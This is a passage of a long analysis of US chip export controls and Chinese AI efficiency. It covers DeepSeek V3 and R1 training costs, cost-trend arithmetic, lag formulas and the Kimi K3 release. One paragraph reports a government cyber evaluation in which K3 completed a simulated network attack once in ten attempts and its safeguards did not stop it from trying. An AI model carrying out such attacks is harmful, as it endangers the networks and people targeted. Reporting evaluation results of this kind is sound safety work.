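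DeepSeek designed its communication methods to address the H800's main weakness. To comply with the October 2022 rule, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. Spreading experts over many chips creates heavy traffic, because each token has to travel to its experts and back. Without these methods, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. DeepSeek allowed each token to visit experts in at most four servers and sent it to each server only once. It also scheduled the work so that chips calculated on one batch while they exchanged data for another.

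These measures hid most of the delay, but Zhao and colleagues report that they tied up as many as 20 of each chip's processing units for communication during training. The team also built a network that could have connected 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, "due to policy and regulatory constraints". They don't say whose policy they mean, though the American controls are the obvious candidate.

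CSIS reports that American university researchers soon reproduced some of the results, so the techniques were real. American companies had already discovered some of these techniques independently but had not published them.

### R1 and the $294,000

DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, it gave the pretrained model questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program rewarded the correct ones. It then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

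score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's score is its distance from the average in standard deviations, which is +1.7 for a correct answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. After 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model had learned to write much longer answers and check its own work, though nobody had shown it how to reason.

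R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated between reinforcement learning and training on selected answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics but not in factual knowledge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against o1's 79.2, and 30.1 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, against o1's 47.0.

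In September 2025, DeepSeek published R1's cost in Nature as 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, and it excludes the trials DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller model. With the full cost of training V3 added, R1 cost about $5.9 million, 20 times as much. CTV News reported the $294,000 as the amount the company had "spent on training its R1 model", far below the figures for American rivals.

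The table shows how widely "the cost" can vary. The third row is based on the assumption that V3's final training run used less than half of the compute spent on developing the model, and in the fourth, the price of the servers is spread over four years.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| R1's additional training | $0.3 million |
| R1 including V3's training | $5.9 million |
| V3's training and experiments | over $11 million |
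| One year's share of the servers | about $410 million |
| All the servers | $1.63 billion |

The right row to use depends on the purpose. Someone repeating a known method needs the price of the run, while someone asking what it takes to build a laboratory like DeepSeek needs the last two rows and the wages.

Amodei gives another reason not to generalise from R1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that every company was still spending little on it, and raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. For a short time, any company with a strong pretrained model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He predicted that this would soon end, and it did. R1's additional training took a twentieth of its total chip-hours, whereas by 2026 American companies were reportedly using more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods.

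### What DeepSeek learned from other companies' models

A cheap training run may benefit from the outputs of a model that was expensive to train. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* mentions media reports that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately add such answers in the last phase of pretraining, when developers often use their best data.

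Other models' answers on the web would not have given DeepSeek much of an advantage, since any company collecting web pages in 2024 would have found them too. Deliberately distilling another model would have given it a real advantage, but public evidence doesn't settle whether DeepSeek did so. R1-Zero's improvement during reinforcement learning is hard to attribute to copying, because the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. The model could still have learned useful patterns from other models' answers before that stage.

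DeepSeek also benefited from knowing that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024 and said it was trained this way, but did not explain how to reproduce it. This knowledge probably spared DeepSeek some experiments, and DeepSeek's figures do not include what OpenAI spent on its own.

### A break or a point on the trend?

Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, in January 2025, so he expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He also judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so a model that cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet to train would have been on trend. But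 DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, and by Amodei's own count the American models it came close to were only 7 to 10 months older, so costs had less time to fall.

Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 was 3.6 to 9 times cheaper. The table shows what different trends predict over 7 to 10 months and keeps his factor of two for quality.

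| Yearly fall in cost | Source | How much cheaper V3 should have been |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | A 2020 paper by Amodei's former team | 2.7 to 3.1 times |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, cited by CSIS | 3.8 to 5.0 times |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4.5 to 6.3 times |

V3 was close to the trend at the two faster rates and ahead of it at the slowest. Few people would defend the slowest rate for 2024, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020. Prices had also been falling quickly before DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost every test at about a tenth of the price.

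Amodei runs a competitor, which weakens his argument. He also chose the factor of two for V3's lower quality himself, while DeepSeek describes V3 as comparable to Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $50 million, training costs were falling threefold a year and the two models were equally good, V3 was 3.6 to 4.7 times cheaper than expected. With Amodei's factor of two, it was only 1.8 to 2.4 times cheaper, a gain the whole field would have made within ten months anyway. The two costs may also not be comparable, because Anthropic may pay more or less than the $2 per chip-hour assumed for V3.

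Epoch AI compared the models' training compute rather than their prices. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released eight months before V3, took about twice as much compute to train and did much worse on tests. If efficiency improves threefold a year, eight months of progress would account for the twofold saving, but not for V3's better scores as well. Epoch AI attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since Llama 3 70B lacked many of V3's design improvements. V3 was therefore more efficient than one would expect from Meta's methods, but not necessarily ahead of the most efficient American laboratories.

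The strongest evidence for a break from the trend is Epoch AI's estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training o1 took about ten times as many. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which came out seven months before V3, the trend explains only about a twofold difference. But Epoch AI calls its o1 figure speculative and warns that many claims about how cheap R1 was were overstated.

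The dates are also evidence against a sudden break. DeepSeek had already used its mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention memory in V2, released in May 2024, eight months before the market fell. V3 used more compute per token than V2 because DeepSeek used its efficiency gains to build a larger model. Investors reacted to R1's popularity a month after the V3 paper, which was more important as engineering.

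V3's efficiency was probably between what the trend predicted and about twice that. A larger jump cannot be ruled out because American companies do not publish the necessary figures. CSIS and Amodei agree that the surprise was a Chinese laboratory reaching this efficiency first, or at least being the first to announce it.

### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

Many commentators in both countries thought so. They claimed that the controls had not held back Chinese AI, and that a strong model no longer needed large numbers of advanced American chips. CSIS finds some merit in the first claim but rejects the second.

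DeepSeek probably bought its H800s legally, before the October 2023 ban, so V3 provides little evidence about the effect of the rules in force when it was released. We can't infer from it what the same team could have done if it had been limited to the H20 from the start.

DeepSeek had a motive to lie about its chips, because training on H100s in its own data centre would have meant a breach of American law. But the analyst Ben Thompson, cited by CSIS, points out that many of its methods make most sense on chips with slow links between them. This is good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but it doesn't show which other chips the company had.

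If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, those chips supplied about two-fifths of its Hopper compute. Unless DeepSeek was renting them abroad, somebody must have smuggled them. Amodei treats the mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only H100s. That is partly fair, but such a large share of banned chips would also be evidence of a serious leak. Nvidia said DeepSeek's work complied fully with the controls.

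Amodei also says the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. This is more convincing for the mixture of experts and the compressed memory, which save resources on any chip, than for the communication methods, which DeepSeek's engineers describe as ways of coping with the H800's slower links.

### Auditing the next claim

The same questions apply whenever a company appears to have matched its rivals for a fraction of the cost.

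- **Which cost?** Find out whether the figure covers one stage of training, the whole final run, the experiments as well, or the company's total spending. Then look for the same kind of figure for the rival. A low price to users is different again, because a company can sell at a loss.
- **Which baseline?** Use the most efficient earlier model of similar ability. If its developer hasn't published the cost, give a range instead of choosing a wasteful model that has better records.
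- **Which date?** Compare when the companies trained the models, and subtract the improvement that the usual trend would have brought in between. News coverage may come months after the technical advance.
- **Which chips?** Check that the number and speed of the chips could have done the work in the time claimed. Find out when the company obtained them and under which rules, and convert mixed fleets to H100-equivalents.
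- **What came from others' models?** Look for training on a rival's outputs, published methods, and earlier models of the company's own that somebody had to pay for. Some of this will be impossible to establish from outside, and the estimate of the company's own contribution should be correspondingly wide.

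## Does an efficiency shock weaken the case for controls?

In the formula for the lag, 12 × ln(*R/m*) ÷ ln(*g*), a sudden gain in efficiency abroad is a jump in *m*, the follower's output per chip relative to the leader's. With the earlier values of *R* = 16 and *g* = 13, and starting from *m* = 1, the lag is 13 months. If the follower then finds a way to train ten times as efficiently and keeps it secret, the lag falls to

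12 × ln(16 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(13) = 2.2 months.

If the leader also adopts the method, *m* returns to 1 and the lag returns to 13 months. How long the shock matters therefore depends on how fast the method spreads.

Chinese developers already seem to get about four times as much from each chip as the simple formula assumes, partly through distillation, so an efficiency shock today would start from a lag closer to 6.5 months.

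| Gain in the follower's efficiency | Lag, starting from 13 months | Lag, starting from 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold, kept private | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Fourfold, kept private | 6.5 | 0 |
| Tenfold, kept private | 2.2 | the follower leads by 4.3 |
| Any gain that the leader matches | 13 | 6.5 |

The measured, backward-looking lag would return to normal more slowly than the real, forward-looking one. Suppose a follower 13 months behind privately makes a tenfold efficiency gain, and the leader releases its first model using the same method six months later. The follower then needs 13 months to match that model, so the forward-looking lag returns to normal at once. But the backward-looking lag stays at about two months until month eight, then grows by a month each month and reaches 13 only in month 19. For the first eight months, nobody could tell from the measured lag whether the leader had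 caught up with the method.

A shock also leaves the delay caused by the controls unchanged, because *m* cancels in the formula for that delay. If the controls have halved Chinese training compute, they delay Chinese developers by 3.2 months both before and after the shock, since without the controls the developers could have applied the new method to twice as many chips. But a lasting rise in the pace of progress would shorten the delay. If *g* rose from 13 to 30, the same loss of chips would delay them by 2.4 months.

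### Reaching a fixed level and staying ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) provides the standard theory of how efficiency affects leaders and followers. In its model, the price of hardware determines how many operations an investment *i* buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and the algorithms determine the performance those operations produce, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Both functions improve with time, so each year a given performance needs less money (the access effect) and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

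The paper illustrates the two effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, who all want "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company and finally the individual. By then, the same improvements have taken the large investor well past X. The example assumes that everyone gets each improvement immediately and that nobody changes how much they spend. In practice, leaders have raised their spending fastest and have kept more of their methods secret since about 2019, and both tend to widen their lead.

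How an efficiency shock affects the case for controls depends on what the controls are for. Every gain in efficiency, whoever discovers it, makes it harder to keep a fixed, dangerous capability out of a rival's hands. But if the aim is to stay ahead, a gain that both sides share does not reduce the leader's advantage.

With Moonshot's Kimi K3, the American lead held, but the aim of keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading was failing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which British and American government testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four closed models had done before, and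 its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Moonshot had promised to let anyone download the model within days, and chip controls can't recall a model once it has been downloaded.

Even without downloads, the rules leave room for small developers. The November 2026 rule on rented compute doesn't apply to Chinese customers who together use fewer than 758 H100s at a site. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on chips with the same processing power, so 758 of them could train it in five months. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then two years from now the same cluster will be able to train a model that would need nine times as much compute today. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) observes that export controls have historically had limited long-run success in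 stopping the spread of technology. That record is evidence against using controls to deny a fixed capability permanently, but it is less informative about using them to keep a lead.

### How fast the entry price falls

The compute needed to match an existing level of AI capability falls every year. Estimates of this rate, called catch-up efficiency, range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

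Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, takes the low figure from work by Ho and colleagues. It covers only pretraining and data up to 2023, and leaves out most of what followers now gain from reasoning methods and from training on stronger models' outputs.

The high figures come from a simpler calculation on models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of ability on Artificial Analysis's index, the calculation fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median rate at which the compute needed falls is 16-fold a year across levels, and a weighted average gives almost 60-fold. Two of Alibaba's models show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute,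 which is a rate of about 40-fold a year.

Critics of the sixtyfold figure point out that the rates at individual levels run from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is fragile. A level's rate is inflated if the first model to reach it used more computation than it needed, as xAI's Grok 3 probably did. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which may also have been wasteful, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at 16-fold. These two models therefore don't explain the whole result, but the average is less reliable than the median. Newer models have also been trained more heavily for the tests, and many reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. About 20-fold a year is a reasonable central guess, but the truth could be anywhere from twofold to 200-fold.

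The next table shows what these rates mean for denying a fixed capability. It assumes that the capability now needs 100 times the compute a follower can put into one training run, and that the follower's stock of chips grows 1.9-fold a year, the rate IFP forecast for China.

| Yearly gain in catch-up efficiency | Time until the follower gets there | Extra delay if its compute is halved |
|---|---|---|
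| 3-fold | 32 months | 4.8 months |
| 20-fold | 15 months | 2.3 months |
| 60-fold | 12 months | 1.8 months |

At the higher rates, halving a country's chips delays it by about two months, which is a serious weakness in any plan to withhold a particular capability with chip controls alone. The short delay doesn't show that the leader's advantage is shrinking, because the leader keeps improving too. These rates also apply only after some developer has reached the capability using the full amount of compute, and followers need less compute partly because they can distill that developer's model. Without a leader to copy, their progress would be slower.

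### Does scarcity make developers more inventive?

Some critics say the controls cause the efficiency shocks that undermine them. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the restrictions a "selection pressure" that forced Chinese developers to become efficient. It cites a RAND finding that Chinese models cost one-tenth to one-sixth as much to operate as comparable American ones.

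Export controls could plausibly encourage efficiency gains. Epoch AI suggests that a laboratory short of compute has more reason to try a radical method that might save a lot of it, while a laboratory planning a very large training run tends to use proven methods because failure would cost it far more. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But those companies make chips, so their experience is better evidence about China's future supply of hardware than about the efficiency of its models. Research spending and patents also measure effort more directly than success.

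The cost comparison depends heavily on the American model chosen. CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model chosen for its similar ability and price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven sets of tasks, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. DeepSeek was therefore competitive on cost, but it no longer had a sixfold to tenfold advantage.

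Three months is a reasonable working estimate of the delay the controls cause. For induced invention to cancel that delay, scarcity would have to raise *m* by a factor of 1.9 and keep it there (12 × ln(1.9) ÷ ln(13) = 3.0). Chinese developers would have to become nearly twice as efficient, relative to American ones, as they would have been without the controls.

That could happen for a while. But DeepSeek's methods for coping with slow links between chips mostly recovered speed that unrestricted chips would have provided. As long as Chinese laboratories publish their methods, American companies can copy the ones that improve efficiency on any chip. If Chinese developers became as secretive as American ones, *m* could stay high for longer, and the argument from scarcity would be stronger.

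### Do algorithms matter more than chips?

Chatham House opposes the controls partly because it believes better algorithms have made a hardware-centred policy obsolete. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) infers from V3 that models would continue to improve even if compute suddenly stopped growing.

Barnett has the best evidence that a chip shortage doesn't prevent invention. He lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. About half needed no more than eight H100s, and about half needed no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. He concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks slowing AI down for safety may be worthwhile, so he had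 little reason to favor this result.

However, his figures cover only the experiments that the papers report. They leave out failed attempts, most of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model, the secret methods of closed laboratories, and everything after pretraining. The compute used per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies would still have many times that much compute, but could run fewer such projects at once than their American rivals.

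Compute also affects how much an innovation improves efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the components gave less than a tenfold saving. Much of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and its advantage over the older type of network grew with scale. The older network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against data explain 88 per cent (on a logarithmic scale) of the progress they could account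 for.

This result reconciles Barnett's finding with the importance of chips. A small team can discover a method on a few chips, and a company with many chips then gets more out of it. If a new method made the follower ten times as efficient at its scale and the leader twenty times as efficient at its own, sharing the method would lengthen a 13-month lag to 16 months. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so applying the result to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. Also, unlike the transformer, most of the innovations they tested helped equally at every size they tried.

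Efficient models can also raise demand for chips. If each answer takes a tenth of the compute and people ask for twenty times as many, total compute use doubles. Pilz and colleagues note that companies' investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, while the cost of reaching a given performance was falling. This is hard to reconcile with the belief that efficient algorithms eliminate demand for chips, though it doesn't prove that falling costs caused the spending.

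A model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to run. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that K3 came second on the company's test of office work but cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Moonshot ran short of servers after releasing K3, as one would expect with a popular model that is expensive to run. A country with few chips can therefore match the quality of a rival's best model but be unable to serve as many people.

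### If returns to compute flatten

A shock would matter less if extra compute no longer improved performance much. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, which appear when a task is nearly solved. Programs could recognise more than 99 per cent of handwritten digits by the early 2000s, so later improvements helped the leaders very little and let everyone else catch up.

Flattening returns to compute wouldn't shorten the lag in months, but each month of lag would mean a smaller difference in ability. A sixteenfold gap in effective compute is four doublings, which would still take 13 months if the leader's effective compute kept growing thirteenfold a year. That gap is 15 index points at 3.8 points per doubling but would be only four at one point per doubling, so most users might not notice that the follower was a year behind.

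Frontier models show no sign of reaching a performance ceiling so far. Epoch AI finds that its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six a year for non-reasoning models. Performance on a single task can still reach a ceiling long before the index does, and many ordinary uses of AI may already be close to one. Near a ceiling, the number of copies a country can run, which depends on chips, starts to matter more than the quality of each copy. Pilz and colleagues give the example of defenders who run many copies of a model to find and block attacks.

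### What happened after R1, V4 and Kimi K3

| Release | First claims | Independent estimate of the lag | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Level with o1, the best American reasoning model | 4.3 months | Lag averaged 6.0 months in January to August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About two months behind, on DeepSeek's own results | About eight months | Kimi K3 overtook it within three months |
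| Kimi K3, July 2026 | American lead "gone" | 4.4 months | American models pulled further ahead in the autumn |

Epoch's index doesn't support crediting R1 with narrowing the American lead. The longest lag on the index was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024, eight months before R1 came out. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more in late 2022, but that "years soon turned to months", most notably with R1.

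R1 brought the lag close to its shortest on record, but the lag then grew again. CAISI still found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones later in 2025, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. By early 2026 the lag had at times exceeded seven months. By then American companies had had a year to use DeepSeek's published methods, so the model of a shared shock predicts this recovery in their lead. Other things also changed that year, including chip supply and the amount of distillation, so the spread of those methods may not have caused the recovery.

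The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ mainly because they use different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that were not public. V4 did well on familiar material, scoring 97 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 92 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 per cent, Opus 60 and GPT-5.5 78. CAISI's combined scale implies that GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4's odds of solving a given task.

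Separately from any efficiency gain, the controls will weaken if DeepSeek succeeds in training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, because China will have more usable compute, which lowers *R*. This could do more lasting damage to the controls than another R1, because a new algorithm can spread to American laboratories within months, while a domestic supply of chips would remain China's own. CAISI's results don't show how V4 performs on Chinese hardware, because CAISI ran the model on Nvidia's H200s and B200s.

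Kimi K3 caused the greatest alarm. The day after its release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow reported that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

There was evidence for these claims. The Decoder reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to take first place in a web design ranking based on people's preferences. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index, where Claude Fable 5 led with 60. scaling01 calculates that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on this index, and that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends continued. The trends on Epoch's index, however, never cross.

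The indexes disagree because they measure different things. More than half of Artificial Analysis's index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, and Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks is also weighted towards agent and image tasks. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent. The British and American testers also measured how well models could write attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for these uneven results. If that is right, K3's strengths depended partly on having stronger American models to learn from.

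K3 also looks more like a larger model than a more efficient one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4. *On Kimi K3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Epoch's later score was about two points higher, so K3 may have been slightly ahead of the trend. Moonshot did introduce at least one new saving, a change to how layers use the outputs of earlier layers. In its experiments, this matched the usual design with 20 per cent less training compute. By the formula, that saving is worth one month for as long as nobody copies the method, but Moonshot published it before releasing K3.

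The gap on Artificial Analysis's index has widened since K3's release. GPT-6 Astra was nine points ahead of K3 by October, and the gap between the best US and Chinese models reached 18 points in November, though version changes make the widening hard to measure precisely. In July, scaling01 estimated from the trend on Epoch's index that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. A Chinese model that reached that level in 2026 would be better evidence of a lasting break from the trend than K3's release-day results.

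### What would show that a shock had overturned the case

If controls are meant to preserve a lead, the clearest evidence that an efficiency shock had weakened the case for them would be Chinese models staying within about two months of the best American ones on private tests for more than a year, while their developers still had a small fraction of the American training compute. A year gives American laboratories time to copy the method and then train a new model, which takes about three months by Epoch's rough figure. The result should hold for several Chinese laboratories, including some that don't distil American models, because gains from distillation would vanish if the leader stopped providing a model to learn from. None of the three releases has come close to this standard.

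Even parity would not quite settle the matter, because Chinese developers might have been ahead with more chips. Their demand for chips is a more direct test. If a new method had made compute unimportant, Chinese companies would stop renting it abroad, and smugglers would no longer find buyers at high prices. Instead, demand has continued. Well after R1, ByteDance and Alibaba were still applying for more than a million H200s. These companies also need chips to serve customers, so their demand doesn't prove that more compute would improve their best models. Internal results from training runs of different sizes would show whether it would, but the companies have little reason to publish them.

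The test is much easier to meet when the aim of controls is to deny a fixed capability. It would be met if one developer trained a dangerous model from scratch on a cluster too small for the rules to cover, such as 700 H100s, and others repeated the result. For example, if such a model could reliably complete the simulated network attack that K3 completed once in ten attempts, chip controls could no longer keep that ability from anyone with a modest budget, even if American laboratories were still a year ahead.

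## What a lead of some months is worth and what the controls cost

The export controls probably account for about three months of a six-month lag. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute around 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies. The same money then buys 1/1.6 as much compute, which by the earlier formula means a delay of 12 × ln(1.6) ÷ ln(13) = 2.2 months. This is a rough check on the three-month figure.

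The value of a two- or three-month lead depends on how people use it and how fast AI is advancing at the time.

### What the months can buy

The most obvious use of a lead is to repair software before a rival can attack it. A model that finds flaws in programs helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders who get it first can fix the flaws it finds. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first model to raise serious national security concerns. Anthropic gave its partners access in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that a Chinese model would match Mythos in March 2027. If export controls account for three of those 11 months, a Chinese model would have matched it in December 2026 without them. The controls' benefit to defenders is then whatever they fix between December and March, which could be a lot or very little.

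The military argument is less direct. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy argues that Chinese cloud companies already serve the country's security agencies and will supply them with AI. Better commercial models would then mean better military ones. But armed forces often take years to adopt new technology, and a three-month difference between models could easily disappear in that time. The difference matters more for hacking and intelligence work, where an agency can start using new software within days.

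For ordinary users, the lag may not matter. Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* defines a lead as the set of tasks that a user can do with one country's models but not with the other's. By that definition, China leads for a company that wants to run a strong model on its own machines without asking the developer's permission. Price matters too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built a coding model on a Chinese open-weight model, and The Decoder suggests that many businesses may come to prefer a cheap model that is good enough.

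A lead can also let developers slow down for safety. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, which is nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

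Amodei also wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already waits 14 days. A 90-day wait would be as long as the delay the controls probably cause, and it would recur with every new frontier model. Each wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, though, because researchers could keep working without the new model.

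### How many copies can run

A capability lag compares the best models on each side but doesn't measure how much work each side's models can do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) treats compute as a limit on the number of AI "employees" a country can run and estimates that the United States can run about ten times as many as China.

Suppose China and the United States had the same model, and each copy needed eight H100s. China could run 575,000 copies on 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and the United States, with five times as much compute, could run 2.9 million. For work that divides easily, such as checking millions of programs for flaws, that difference could matter more than having a model a few months more advanced. Extra copies help much less with a problem that only a better model can solve.

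ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast recorded after the release of Kimi K3, discusses whether compute ratios matter more than the capability gap. The ratios probably do matter more where the best Chinese models are open-weight, since the US and China can then run the same model, and how much each can use it depends on how many chips it has. Halving a country's compute would immediately halve the number of copies it could run, but would delay its best model by only about three months.

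### When AI speeds up AI research

According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times as long as the follower. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as long.

The lag may not stay at six months, however. Suppose the follower is seven points behind on an index, the leader has been gaining 14 points a year, and AI assistance then doubles the leader's pace to 28. If the follower gets equally good assistance at the same time, perhaps by using the leader's products, the gap stays at seven points and the lag falls to three months. If the follower must first build an assistant as good as the leader's, that takes six months at the old pace, and the follower is 14 points behind by then. Both sides now gain 28 points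 a year, so the lag is still six months, but the gap in ability has doubled.

Chinese developers can probably get some of the benefit early. American companies now hide their models' reasoning, but ChinaTalk points out that a customer who has Claude edit files and run tests can still see each action it takes. Rivals can collect those actions and train on them. AI research is mostly software work, so they can copy the skills that would speed it up.

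The AI Futures Project models a much more extreme acceleration. In its scenario, AI systems enlarge the pool of research talent a thousandfold, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast because researchers still need chips to test their ideas. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal more than six years of progress at the ordinary pace. Nobody has observed such an acceleration, and the factor of 25 depends on the group's own assumptions. But anyone who expects even a fraction of that speedup has good reason to value every month of lead.

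Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold compute advantage as a lead of one to two years. It argues that a lead matters much less without recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### When the leader slows down

ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American models, data or methods to follow. It calls this following "drafting", as in cycling. On this basis, it disputed the common assumption that Chinese developers would carry on at the same rate and overtake American ones if the Americans slowed down.

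The estimate adds the Institute for Progress's 6.5 months for distillation to the measured lag, so it is no more reliable than that 6.5-month figure. The total would exceed 15 months if it used ChinaTalk's slightly higher value for drafting and included the two months of lead that ChinaTalk thinks are missed because American models are released late.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, American developers limit what goes into their models, for example by using less compute. By the earlier formula, halving their training compute would shorten their lead by 3.2 months, and cutting compute by three-quarters would shorten the lead by 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. That is plausible if compute is halved. A much deeper cut could eliminate the lead, although Chinese developers would also have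 less to copy as it shrank.

In the second, developers keep building at full speed but hold each model back for longer before releasing it. If they held models for an extra six months, China would seem to catch up, because most measurements use release dates. The real gap might not shrink, since Chinese laboratories would be learning from models six months older than before. It could still narrow if spies or departing employees passed on the new methods before release.

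American developers would lose some income from a delay, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals.

### Whether any lead will be enough

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China and should therefore make it "as large as possible". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

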